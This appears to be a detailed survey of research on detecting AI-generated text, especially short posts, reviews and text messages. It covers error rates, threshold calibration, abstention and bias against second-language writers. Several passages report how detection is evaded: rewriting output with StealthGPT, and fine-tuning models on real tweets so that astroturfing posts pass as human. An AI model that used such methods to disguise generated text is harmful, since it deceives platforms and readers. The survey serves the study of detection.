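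The machine passages were also not very convincing imitations of human writing. Human product reviews were written at a seventh-grade reading level, and GPT-4.1's at a thirteenth-grade level. One of the short human examples is a blogger's joke about short people. GPT-4.1's version is a note on respectful language, and Claude Sonnet 4's is a polite refusal to write such jokes. A detector that recognises a chatbot's usual style would easily catch both, but someone using a chatbot to write fake blog posts would not publish a refusal.

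Jabarian and Imas tested one evasion method by running all the AI-generated passages through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites text to evade detectors. GPTZero then missed 56% to 68% of the product and restaurant reviews, depending on the model, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

A paid detector such as GPTZero can do worse than one that anyone can run, such as Fast-DetectGPT. On 569 essays from Gehring and Paaßen's dataset, GPTZero had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for Fast-DetectGPT. Essays that a model had only corrected were counted as human-written.

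### Choosing a detector by a cap on false positives

Detectors use different scales, so a score of 0.9 from one may not mean the same as a 0.9 from another. Jabarian and Imas suggest comparing them by a policy cap, the largest false-positive rate that an organisation will accept. The organisation runs each detector on known human texts, raises the detector's threshold until the rate is within the cap, and then counts how many machine texts each detector misses. A school might choose a very low cap, while a platform that only sends flagged posts to a moderator might accept a higher one.

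The next table gives the shares missed in the whole collection. Each range covers the four language models.

| Detector | Missed at a cap of 0.5% | Missed at a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero was excellent at the higher cap on false positives, but it could meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing. About 0.7% of the human passages scored so high that no threshold could separate them from machine text.

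The method is sound, but these numbers do not apply to short messages. Half of the passages were excerpts from novels, with an average length of 967 words. A platform for short posts would have to repeat the procedure with its own human-written posts, and it would need a great many of them, because one false positive among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. Jabarian and Imas included a cap of 0.01%, which cannot be tested with a collection of this size.

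Price may also matter at large volumes. Pangram charged about $0.0016 for each passage under 50 words, and GPTZero charged about $0.0040. Checking a million such posts a day would cost roughly $1,600 a day with Pangram and $4,000 with GPTZero.

### Scientific text at 100 characters

Quaremba and colleagues tested a linear probe on much shorter texts. At each token, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, one for each layer. The probe takes the lists for the last token, reduces each to 100 numbers, and uses learned weights to add them up into a score. One version trains a separate probe for every layer and averages the scores, and another trains a single probe on all the layers together.

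Quaremba and colleagues used scientific abstracts for the length test. They trained each detector separately at each length and compared the probes with a RoBERTa classifier.

| Characters | Tokens, roughly | AUROC, averaged probes | AUROC, single probe | AUROC, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| 50 | 13 | 0.823 | 0.824 | 0.883 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.969 |
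| 150 | 38 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.936 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97 at 100 characters is high for a text shorter than the message to Annie, but it still leaves many errors at a strict threshold. If human and machine scores follow normal curves of equal width, these detectors would catch between 33% and 62% of the machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. The figures are also somewhat erratic, with RoBERTa doing worse at 150 characters than at 100. That is more likely due to chance in its training than to length.

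On the same assumption about normal curves, the averaged probes would catch about 43% of machine texts from 25 characters, or about six tokens, at a false-positive rate of 5%. That is surprisingly high, since Binoculars caught only 10.5% of ten-token passages at the same rate in Janga and Zhan's test. The probes probably do this well only because they had learned how particular models tend to begin abstracts. Scientific abstracts have few usual openings, and a model may strongly prefer one of them.

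### Why the figures need not carry over

A detector trained and tested on one genre can rely on features that exist only in that genre. Quaremba and colleagues measured how much performance drops across genres, using full-length texts from four: scientific abstracts, Reddit posts, Yelp reviews and news. RoBERTa had an AUROC of almost exactly 1 when it was trained and tested on the same genre, but its average fell to between 0.78 and 0.91 when it was tested on a different one. The averaged probes did better across genres, at 0.94 to 0.99.

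Quaremba and colleagues did not repeat this test with shortened texts. The loss could well be larger there, because a short text may contain only the conventions of its genre. There is no obvious reason why a probe trained on the first 100 characters of abstracts would work on the first 100 characters of a complaint to a landlord.

Zero-shot scores, which need no training, also did barely better than guessing on first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with an AUROC of 0.52 for log-likelihood and 0.57 for Binoculars. People who write for Wikipedia follow strict conventions, and language models train on their articles, so the human text is probably about as predictable as the machine text.

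Differences in length can mislead a classifier too. The best feature-based classifiers of Pudasaini and colleagues did very well on the collection of essays, news and fiction, where one had an F1 score of 96.9 out of 100. The same classifier scored 67.2 on a second collection, with shorter and more varied texts. The F1 score combines precision with the share of machine texts caught.

One possible reason is that shorter texts contain fewer grammatical mistakes. Human texts in the first collection averaged 14.1 mistakes and machine texts 6.4. Human texts in the second averaged only 5.3, mainly because they were less than half as long. A classifier that had learned to associate few mistakes with machines would tend to mislabel the typical human text in the second collection as machine-written, and would be even more likely to mislabel a text message.

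Training on varied text reduces the risk. When Pudasaini and colleagues trained their classifiers on the second collection instead, the classifiers scored between 78 and 83 on the first, about as well as on the second. These results are steadier but not very good. New models are another difficulty. A classifier trained on the first collection detected most text from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but failed on GPT-5.2.

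A high AUROC on short abstracts shows that a detector can find evidence of AI generation in 25 tokens under favourable conditions. It does not give the error rate for a message from an unknown source, because in real use genre, length and model all vary at once and nobody labels the messages in advance.

### Training aimed at short text

Developers can also adapt a detector's training to short text. In 2023, Tian and colleagues proposed an influential method for this, known as MPU. It is based on the fact that many short machine texts could just as well have been written by a person. Ordinary training labels a machine-written sentence such as "Thank you for your letter" as machine text, which pushes the classifier to find a difference from human writing where there is none. MPU treats short machine texts as partly unlabelled, and the shorter the text, the smaller the penalty for classifying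 it as human. It also shortens some of the training texts at random, so that the classifier is trained on many lengths.

In *Generative AI Authorship Verification Of Tri-Sentence Analysis Base On The Bert Model*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) used MPU in an entry for PAN, a yearly competition in identifying authors. They split the training texts into three-sentence pieces, gave each piece the label of the whole text, and trained BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, to classify the pieces. For a new text, the detector classifies each piece and averages the results.

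The entry by Huang, Chen and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.972 for Binoculars. On the hardest of nine variants of the test, the entry was 88% accurate and Binoculars 34%. These are good results for a small model, but they don't measure its performance on three-sentence texts, because the final verdict draws on every piece of a longer article. The team did not test the classifier without MPU, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from MPU.

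The comparison by Wu and colleagues is more informative about MPU, though it too used full-length texts. They trained several classifiers on ChatGPT text and tested them on text from six models at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. On average, the MPU detector caught 84% of essays and 91% of news articles, while an ordinary classifier, ChatGPT Detector, caught 55% and 76%. The difference was greatest for Claude's text, where the MPU detector caught 60% of essays and 76% of news articles, and ChatGPT Detector caught 2% and 12%. Learning that some machine text looks human may have kept the MPU detector from relying on patterns specific to ChatGPT, but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

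Wu and colleagues added a method that first classifies each small group of sentences, removes a limited number that it rates as almost certainly human-like, and then classifies what remains. This raised the MPU detector's average from 84% to 87% on essays and from 91% to 92% on news. The method helps little with short messages, since removing a sentence from the message to Annie would leave only two. Wu and colleagues consider single sentences inherently hard to judge and designed the method for paragraphs.

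The linear probes may be more practical because they came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 training examples, far fewer than RoBERTa needed. A platform could therefore train a probe on its own short posts, to match the style and length of its users' writing, and retrain it when a new model appears. It would still need a large set of human posts to measure the false-positive rate.

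### Minimum lengths in practice

Some detectors reject short text and others score almost any text, but getting a score is no evidence that it is reliable. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram and GPTZero scored every passage under 50 words, while Originality.ai scored some and returned a "length filter" error for others. GPTZero also offers verdicts on single sentences.

Many universities use Turnitin's detector. According to Pudasaini and colleagues, the company puts its false-positive rate below 4% for a sentence and below 1% for a whole document. A text message is closer in length to a sentence.

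OpenAI's 2023 classifier required at least 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens, which is more than six full text messages. The company withdrew it within six months of its release.

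## False accusations, thresholds and refusing to judge

A minimum length, such as OpenAI's 1,000 characters, is a crude protection against false accusations. To choose one well, an operator needs to know how often a detector wrongly flags human writing at each length and how much machine text it catches. Janga and Zhan measured both on passages of 10 to 200 tokens.

### What three zero-shot detectors caught

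The human passages came from Wikipedia, news articles and Amazon reviews, all older than today's chatbots. For the machine passages, Janga and Zhan gave two open-weight chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, the first sentence of a human passage and asked for a short text on the same topic. They cut every passage to its first 10, 20, 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens. They then scored the shortened passages with log-likelihood, Binoculars and log-rank, which uses each token's place in the scoring model's list of likely next tokens. They set a separate threshold for each detector at each length, aiming to flag 5% of human passages.

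| Tokens | Log-likelihood | Log-rank | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 20 | 5.1% | 4.6% | 13.0% |
| 30 | 9.7% | 7.4% | 15.7% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 21.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 37.0% | 59.1% |

The table shows the share of machine passages caught. At ten tokens, log-likelihood caught 3.7% of them and flagged 4.8% of the human passages, so flagging passages at random would have worked slightly better. Binoculars was the best detector at every length, but at 200 tokens it still missed two in five machine passages.

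The rates also varied widely by kind of text. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 85% of the machine-written reviews, 42% of the news and 34% of the encyclopedia text. Few of the news articles were that long, so reviews had more weight at 200 tokens than at shorter lengths. If all three kinds counted equally, the overall rate at 200 tokens would be about 54% instead of 59%.

Log-likelihood's detection rate depended heavily on which model wrote the text. It caught 61% of Llama's 200-token passages and under 12% of Mistral's. At 50 tokens, it flagged Mistral's passages less often than human ones. Binoculars detected both models' text about equally well, which matters when checking a comment from an unknown source.

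### A threshold that fits only one length

An operator who uses one threshold for all text lengths gets a different false-positive rate at each length. Janga and Zhan call this threshold drift. In the earlier coin example, an observer with 200 tosses called a coin biased if it gave at least 117 heads, or 58.5%, and wrongly called a fair coin biased at most once in 100 trials. If the observer applies the same 58.5% threshold to 40 tosses, 24 heads are enough. A fair coin gives at least that many in about 13 trials out of 100.

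The same happens to a detector that averages token scores, as long as human text has the same average score at every length. Short passages vary more around that average, so more of them cross the threshold by luck. If the operator set the threshold on passages of n₀ tokens, the false-positive rate at n tokens is

> FPR = 1 − Φ(z · √(n/n₀))

Here z is the same as in the minimum-length formula, 2.33 for a 1% rate, and Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. The rate rises from 1% to 5% at half the original length and to 12.2% at a quarter. A threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of 200-token human passages would wrongly flag about 15% of human messages as long as the one to Annie.

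Binoculars has a stable average score on human text, and its false positive rate rose at shorter lengths much as the formula predicts. Janga and Zhan set the threshold to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens. The same threshold flagged 16.7% at 50 tokens, 24.0% at 20 and 29.4% at 10. The formula gives 36% at 10 tokens, but a normal curve fitted to the actual scores gives 29%. The formula probably overshoots because the scores spread out less at short lengths than it assumes.

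Log-likelihood drifted the other way, because its average for human text falls at short lengths. A threshold set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged only 1% at ten tokens. But the detector had become almost useless, because under the normal curves that Janga and Zhan fitted to the scores, it would catch only about 1% of machine passages too.

An operator who looks only at how much machine text a detector catches can easily miss drift in its false positive rate. In Janga and Zhan's simulation, a threshold set for 1% false positives at 200 tokens caught 60% of machine text at that length and 52.5% at ten tokens, but at ten tokens it also flagged 29.5% of human text. With a threshold that kept false positives at 1% at ten tokens, the detector caught 4.3% of machine text.

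### Setting the threshold separately for each length

Comparing each text with human texts of similar length remedies drift. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, were the first to do this for AI-text detectors with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Janga and Zhan applied the same idea to much narrower length ranges.

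The operator collects m human passages of about the same length as the new text and scores them all. The new text then gets a p-value:

> p = (1 + number of human passages that score at least as high) / (m + 1)

Suppose a platform has 999 human comments of about 20 tokens, and 19 of them score at least as high as a new comment. The p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%. A detector would flag the comment with a 5% limit but not with a 1% limit.

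If a person wrote the new comment, and it comes from the same population as the other 999, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 1,000. So it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top 50. This holds for any detector, good or bad, because it depends only on the ranking.

Limiting false accusations to 1% requires at least 99 human passages, because with fewer, even the highest score would not give a low enough p-value. But a threshold based on so few passages is unreliable. In simulations with 100 passages and a 1% target, the actual rate usually fell between 0.02% and 3.7%, depending on which passages were in the collection. With 2,000 passages, the range narrowed to 0.6–1.4%.

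The method worked as intended on the real passages. Janga and Zhan divided their documents at random 300 times, and the average false-positive rate was between 4.9% and 5.1% for every detector at every length. With a single threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human passages at ten tokens and 1.4% at 100. Zhu and colleagues' default intervals are 100 tokens wide, so a platform for short posts would need narrower ones.

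Even after calibration by length, the false-positive rate can still differ between kinds of writing. At 50 tokens, log-likelihood flagged about 5% of human passages overall, but 13.2% of those from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from the news. The Wikipedia passages were more predictable, so they took most of the high ranks. Zhu and colleagues collected more than 113,000 human texts from 15 sources to make calibration realistic. This helps an operator whose texts come in the same mixture, but the guarantee covers only the mixture as a whole.

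Calibration cannot add evidence that a text lacks. At ten tokens, it lowered Binoculars' false-positive rate from 29.4% to about 5%, but at that threshold the detector caught only 10.5% of machine-generated passages.

### When a detector should give no verdict

Janga and Zhan propose that a detector should abstain at lengths where it catches too little machine text. The operator chooses a floor, which is the lowest true-positive rate at which the detector is worth using. The operator then tests the detector on known machine passages in each range of lengths. If the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true-positive rate is below the floor, the detector returns "insufficient evidence at this length" for every text in that range.

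The decision to abstain depends on a text's length, not its score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds for texts that get a verdict. With a floor of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. With a floor of 30%, all three gave verdicts on 200-token passages but on nothing shorter.

The rule is lenient because it uses the upper end of the interval, so an operator with little test data abstains less often. Suppose a detector catches five of 20 machine passages. The interval runs from about 9% to 49%, so the detector would pass a floor of 30% although its measured rate is 25%. An operator who wants to be sure the detector reaches the floor should use the lower end.

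Even when the rule allows a verdict, a text below the threshold gets the label "human". For Binoculars at 200 tokens, that label would cover 41% of machine passages, so "not flagged" would be more accurate.

Turnitin already abstains on short essays, and in 2023 it raised its minimum length from 150 words to 300 (Campus Technology, *Turnitin*, 2023). Adamson, in *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*, explains that a check of 800,000 older documents had shown a "slightly higher-than-comfortable" false-positive rate below 300 words. Three hundred words is about 400 tokens, ten times the length of the message to Annie. A social platform with the same minimum would hardly ever give a verdict.

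### How many flags are right

More than 5% of a detector's flags can be wrong even when its false-positive rate is 5%. Suppose a platform runs Binoculars, at the rates above, on a million comments of 20 tokens each, and AI wrote 10% of them.

| Written by | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI (100,000 comments) | 13,000 | 87,000 |
| People (900,000 comments) | 45,000 | 855,000 |

Only 13,000 of the 58,000 flags are correct, so a flag raises the chance that AI wrote a comment from 10% to about 22%. The absence of a flag lowers it to just over 9%.

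The share of flags that are correct depends on the share of comments written by AI, which a platform rarely knows. If AI wrote 1% of the comments, fewer than 3% of the flags would be correct, compared with 72% if it wrote half of them.

A more powerful detector would still make many false accusations if its false-positive rate stayed at 5%. If it caught every AI comment, it would correctly flag 100,000 comments and wrongly flag the same 45,000, so nearly a third of its flags would be wrong. For 95% of flags to be right at a true-positive rate of 13%, the false-positive rate would have to be below about 1 in 1,300. A threshold strict enough to achieve that would also catch far fewer AI comments.

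Better detectors exist, at least on some texts. At the rates Jabarian and Imas measured for the commercial detector Pangram on passages under 50 words, about 90% of the flags in this example would be correct. There would still be 10,800 false flags, even though those rates come from a fairly easy test.

### Who gets accused

An average false-positive rate can also hide large differences between groups of writers. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of all writers, and all of those it wrongly flags belong to a group that makes up 5% of the total, it wrongly flags 20% of that group. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) warned of such uneven errors, though it considered the evidence of bias against non-native English writers insufficient at the time.

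That evidence came mainly from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 practice essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. All seven wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, so checking with another of these detectors would not have helped those writers.

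The likely reason is that people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable, and many detectors treat predictable text as machine-written. Liang and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average rate at which detectors flagged the essays fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. The second result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had written part of the text, which could itself have raised the rate. That can't explain the first result, which suggests that honest second-language writers could reduce their risk of a false accusation by using AI.

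The study was small, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2. The essays' short length may also have made the results worse. Adamson, a scientist at Turnitin, points out that all the TOEFL essays had fewer than 150 words. In Turnitin's test, the gap between native and non-native writers was small and not statistically significant for texts of at least 300 words. It was larger between 150 and 300 words, where the false-positive rate was also well above the company's 1% target. Turnitin has an obvious interest in reporting a small gap for longer texts, but the result for shorter texts goes against that interest and suggests that bias grows as texts get shorter.

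The bias looks less uniform in larger studies. In *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students. Most detectors flagged English learners more often, but the effect was usually small, and the more accurate detectors tended to show less bias overall. The estimates controlled for how predictable each essay was, so they may leave out some of the bias that Liang and colleagues described, which works through predictability.

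Seven detectors wrongly flagged essays by non-White English learners significantly more often than other essays, while only one did so for White English learners. There were nearly eight times as many essays by non-White learners, which also made a difference easier to detect statistically for that group.

The choice of detector and threshold can matter far more than the writer's background. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional human editing. On the unedited manuscripts from before ChatGPT, log-likelihood flagged 99.8% at its default threshold, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25% and Binoculars flagged almost none. Rates near 100% show mainly that the default threshold did not suit academic prose. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so these figures do not measure bias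 between groups.

Editing lowered the rate for the classifier MAGE from 17% to 8% but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32%. A writer who pays for English editing might therefore be less likely to be falsely flagged by one detector and more likely to be flagged by another.

Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”*, report that detectors flagged 75–85% of letters to a medical journal after AI had polished them for readability, regardless of the writers' language background. If non-native writers use such tools more, they will be flagged more often. Whether these flags are false depends on whether the applicable rules forbid AI polishing.

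Autistic writers have also reported false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The gap remained when they cut the posts to exactly 300 words. However, the difference is small, the detector is outdated, and the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic. The detector was also more likely to flag shorter posts, even though every post had at least 1,000 characters.

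None of these studies measured bias on texts as short as a comment or text message, and Janga and Zhan did not test non-native writing. Their results for Wikipedia and the news show how much rates can differ at 50 tokens, so a low average rate on short posts does not guarantee a low rate for any particular group.

In July 2025, the student complaints ombudsman for England and Wales published four cases about alleged AI use. According to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students*, three involved international or second-language students, and the ombudsman upheld three of the four complaints at least in part. In one case, the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Four published cases cannot show how common such mistakes are.

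### Can better detectors prevent false accusations?

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering cannot remove false accusations, because people write differently and a detector has no information about how a particular person writes. Garland applies the inequality TPR ≤ FPR + TV to each writer separately. If the total variation distance between one person's texts and a model's is δ, that person's false-positive rate must be at least TPR − δ.

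In Garland's example, 10% of students write within a distance of 0.05 of AI text, and a detector catches 80% of AI essays. The detector must then wrongly flag each of those students at least 75% of the time. Even if it never flags anyone else, the average false positive rate across all students is at least 7.5%, or 750 false accusations among 10,000 students. A university could instead require a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student. The detector could then catch at most 6% of AI essays if the closest student is at a distance of 0.05.

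The inequality is sound, but the numbers are invented, and Garland says that nobody has measured the real ones. They are hard to measure because a classifier that fails to tell a group's writing from AI text may just be a poor classifier, although one that succeeds proves that the distance between the two is large.

Pangram's results suggest that the overlap is sometimes small. If its measured error rates on passages under 50 words are accurate, no more than about 1.3% of the human writers could have been within 0.05 of the machine text. But the models in that test often wrote in an obvious chatbot style. Asking a model to imitate ordinary comments would bring its text much closer to human writing.

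The overlap grows as texts get shorter, since a person who is easy to tell from a model over 1,000 words may be nearly indistinguishable from it over 20. A weak detector can still keep false accusations rare, because the inequality sets a low minimum for the false-positive rate when the detector catches few AI texts. At a true-positive rate of 13%, that minimum is 8% for a writer at a distance of 0.05 from the model. The argument is a stronger objection to any detector claimed to catch most short AI texts while wrongly flagging almost nobody.

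Garland recommends that universities test a detector on known human writing from each group of students and each type of assignment, and set separate thresholds. This would expose biases that an average hides. Social platforms would find this harder because they usually do not know a commenter's first language. A higher threshold for one group would also let through more AI text from that group.

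### Using weak scores for triage

A weak score could still help decide which texts deserve a closer look. In the example of a million comments, a moderator who reads the 58,000 flagged ones will find 13,000 written by AI. A random sample of the same size would contain about 5,800. Nobody has to remove a comment or accuse its author because of the flag alone. Turnitin defends its scores similarly, with Adamson advising teachers to use them to start a conversation with the student.

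Human review of a flagged text may add nothing, because a moderator who reads a 20-token comment has the same 20 tokens as the detector. Stowe and colleagues asked three experts to judge whether students or a language model had written a set of texts, and their accuracy was between 45% and 53%, about the same as guessing. If reviewers cannot tell either, they may defer to the detector's score and endorse a false accusation.

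Triage also burdens people who post often. At a false-positive rate of 5%, someone who writes 100 comments can expect about five false flags, and someone whose style resembles a model's can expect more. If the platform adds up the flags on each account, its most active human users will soon look suspicious.

Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone, and Garland gives the same advice about detection scores in misconduct cases. Using a detector for triage is defensible if reviewers can check evidence the detector did not have, such as a student's drafts or an account's other posts, and if a flag has no consequences until they have checked it.

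## Social posts, comments and text messages

Janga and Zhan made their short passages by cutting down encyclopedia articles, news stories and reviews. Posts and text messages are already short, and people write them differently, using slang, dropping apostrophes, pasting in headlines and answering questions that appear only in the previous message. These habits could help a detector if models don't share them, but they could also mislead it.

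### How short messages differ from cut-down prose

Slang was a poor sign of a human writer in *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025), which compared 11,000 human tweets with AI-generated posts on the same subjects. Two of Meta's Llama models used more slang than people did, though they favoured "ppl" and "omg" where people wrote "lol" and "u". Swearing was a better sign, because standard chatbots hardly ever swear, but only about 3.5% of the human tweets contained a swear word.

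Length was a clearer sign that GPT-4o had written a post. Its posts averaged 210 characters, compared with 140 for the human tweets, and emojis were nearly ten times as common. After further training on real tweets, these differences almost disappeared, and swearing became about as common in the model's posts as in people's.

Many short posts leave the writer little choice of wording. In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) had a model write new posts from the facts in human posts about earthquakes, hurricanes and other disasters. In 7% of cases, the result was identical to the human post after light proofreading, so no detector could have told the two apart. If a post only quotes other text, such as a headline, a detector can at best judge who wrote that text.

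Replies often make sense only in context. A moderator who reads the whole thread may notice that "same, but only the blue one" doesn't fit any earlier message, but a detector that scores the reply alone cannot use this evidence.

People also use AI to correct their own writing. Zhou and Zhan had a model fix only the mistakes in the human posts. It left about half of the posts unchanged, and the corrections barely changed the detectors' scores. Heavier polishing can affect detection much more, as it did for the AI-polished letters to a medical journal.

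### Known models and private ones

Dawkins and colleagues were interested in astroturfing, the faking of widespread public support for a cause. They generated 505,159 English posts on 11 contested topics, including abortion, Brexit and COVID-19. Some posts came from standard versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models, and others came from versions the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary tweets. The human tweets all dated from before March 2022.

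The table gives the results for GPT-4o. The first detector is a RoBERTa classifier that the researchers trained on posts from the same model it had to detect. The second is the commercial detector GPTZero, which they used without modification. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, fine-tuned model | Caught at 1% FPR, standard model | Caught at 1% FPR, fine-tuned model |
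|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% | 100% | 12.9% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% | 85.8% | 0.5% |

Both detectors did well on the standard model, although a typical tweet is only about 35 tokens long. Fine-tuning made the posts harder to detect, even for a classifier trained on thousands of examples from the model that wrote them. In practice, an attacker would keep the fine-tuned model private, so nobody else would have those examples. A classifier trained on the standard GPT-4o's posts was only 50.5% accurate on the fine-tuned model's posts.

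Training a classifier on posts from a closely related model partly makes up for not having examples from the exact model. A classifier trained on posts from one fine-tuned GPT-4o was 69% accurate on posts from another. For the smallest Llama model, the same substitution lowered accuracy from 86% to 78%. Dawkins and colleagues conclude that detection isn't feasible if the exact model is private. Their conclusion is fair for a platform that has to avoid false accusations, but most of the drop in accuracy for GPT-4o came from the fine-tuning itself rather than the lack of access to the model.

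Human readers did no better. The researchers asked 250 people to label tweets as human or AI-generated, and discarded the answers of 94 who had accepted obvious chatbot boilerplate as human. The rest were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from the standard GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version. Participants expected AI posts to be formal and grammatical, with too many emojis and hashtags, which helped them identify the standard model's tweets but misled them about the fine-tuned model's.

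### Imitations of Reddit and Telegram users

Trokhymovych and colleagues made their AI messages by having models imitate particular people, so a detector could not rely on a generic chatbot style. They then measured how well detectors did at different message lengths. The table shows the AUROC for four of the detectors. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built one classifier, OSM-Det, for social media in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*.

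| Detector | Up to 50 characters | 50–150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier trained on the imitations | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.620 | 0.673 | 0.781 |
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| OSM-Det | 0.577 | 0.643 | 0.591 |

Fifty characters are about 13 tokens. The trained classifier's AUROC rose by about 7.5% from the shortest messages to the longest. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the share of AI messages caught at a 1% false-positive rate would rise much more, from 37% to 83%. For Binoculars, that share would rise from 3% to 11%.

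The platform made little difference. The trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.980 on Reddit and 0.954 on Telegram, where messages tend to be shorter. Binoculars did slightly better on Telegram than on Reddit, so length cannot be the only reason for the classifier's gap.

The generating model mattered more, especially for detectors that had not seen its text before. The trained classifier's AUROC was 0.978 on messages from Gemma (8 billion parameters) and 0.961 on messages from Qwen (235 billion). For a classifier trained on the *MultiSocial* collection, AUROC fell from 0.812 on Gemma's messages to 0.596 on Qwen's. A test that uses only small models can therefore greatly overstate how well a detector works on text from a large one.

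Trokhymovych and colleagues also gave the generating model some of the user's earlier conversations in half the cases. The imitations became harder to detect, and the trained classifier's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.953. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98 in 16 of the 17 languages and 0.733 in Chinese.

The classifiers did much worse on tweets from real bot accounts, with an AUROC of about 0.72 for single messages. Under the same assumption about normal curves, they would catch about 7% of AI messages at a 1% false-positive rate. The classifier trained on *MultiSocial* did even worse. The bots used older models and were fairly easy to spot, so today's bots may well be harder to catch.

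### Clues that come from the test

A classifier can also score well for reasons unrelated to how people and models write. Zhou and Zhan checked for this in their disaster posts. The human posts averaged 15 words, or 95 characters, about as long as the average text message. The AI posts came from a model trained to write posts of this kind.

Existing detectors were close to useless. Zhou and Zhan tried Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with five pairs of language models each, and asked four chatbots who had written each post. These 14 detectors had AUROCs between 0.402 and 0.517, and most of them rated the AI posts as slightly more human than the real ones. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of human posts, the best of the 14 caught 3.6% of the AI posts and flagged 5.5% of the human ones.

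Retraining the last layer of OSM-Det on posts about other disasters raised its AUROC from 0.521 to 0.817, which seemed to solve the problem. Zhou and Zhan then built a much cruder classifier that ignored wording and used only seven features, such as length, hashtags, links and whether the post contained "RT", the old sign for a retweet. On original human posts and plain factual AI posts, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.733 for the retrained detector.

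The main clue was a stray "RT" in 11% of the AI posts and none of the human posts, left by accident when the researchers removed invented usernames from the AI posts during data cleaning. After they removed such clues from all the posts and retrained the detector, its AUROC on this comparison fell to 0.594.

Similar clues may have helped in other tests. Links were about seven times as common in the real Reddit and Telegram messages as in the imitations. Dawkins and colleagues deleted links and usernames from their tweets before testing, because the fine-tuned models could not produce realistic ones. Leaving them in raised accuracy on the fine-tuned GPT-4o from 72% to 79%. An attacker could easily add real links, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

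### Scams, reviews and private messages

Detecting scams and detecting AI-generated text are different tasks. A person can type a fake parcel notice that asks for a small fee, and a dentist can use a chatbot to write an honest appointment reminder. A good scam filter should block the parcel notice and let the reminder through, while a perfect AI-text detector would flag only the reminder.

Studies of scam messages can easily confuse detecting scams with detecting AI authorship. If researchers compare AI-written scams with ordinary human messages, a detector can score highly just by recognising scams. To measure how well it detects AI authorship, they need to compare AI-written scams with human-written ones.

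Short texts often give much better evidence of their purpose, such as a request for money or help, than of whether a person or an AI wrote them. Zhou and Zhan cite VictimFinder, a classifier that identified requests for rescue in social media posts with an F1 score of 0.919. They warn against filtering such posts with an AI-text detector, since it could discard a real plea that a victim had translated with a chatbot. It would also let through a false rumour that a person had typed.

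The same distinction applies to reviews. A paid reviewer can write a fake review by hand, while a real customer may use a chatbot to tidy up an honest complaint. Authorship matters more in astroturfing. Dawkins and colleagues note that the opinions in such a campaign need not be false, because the deception is in pretending that many independent people are posting them. But an AI-text detector would still miss posts that a campaign hired people to write.

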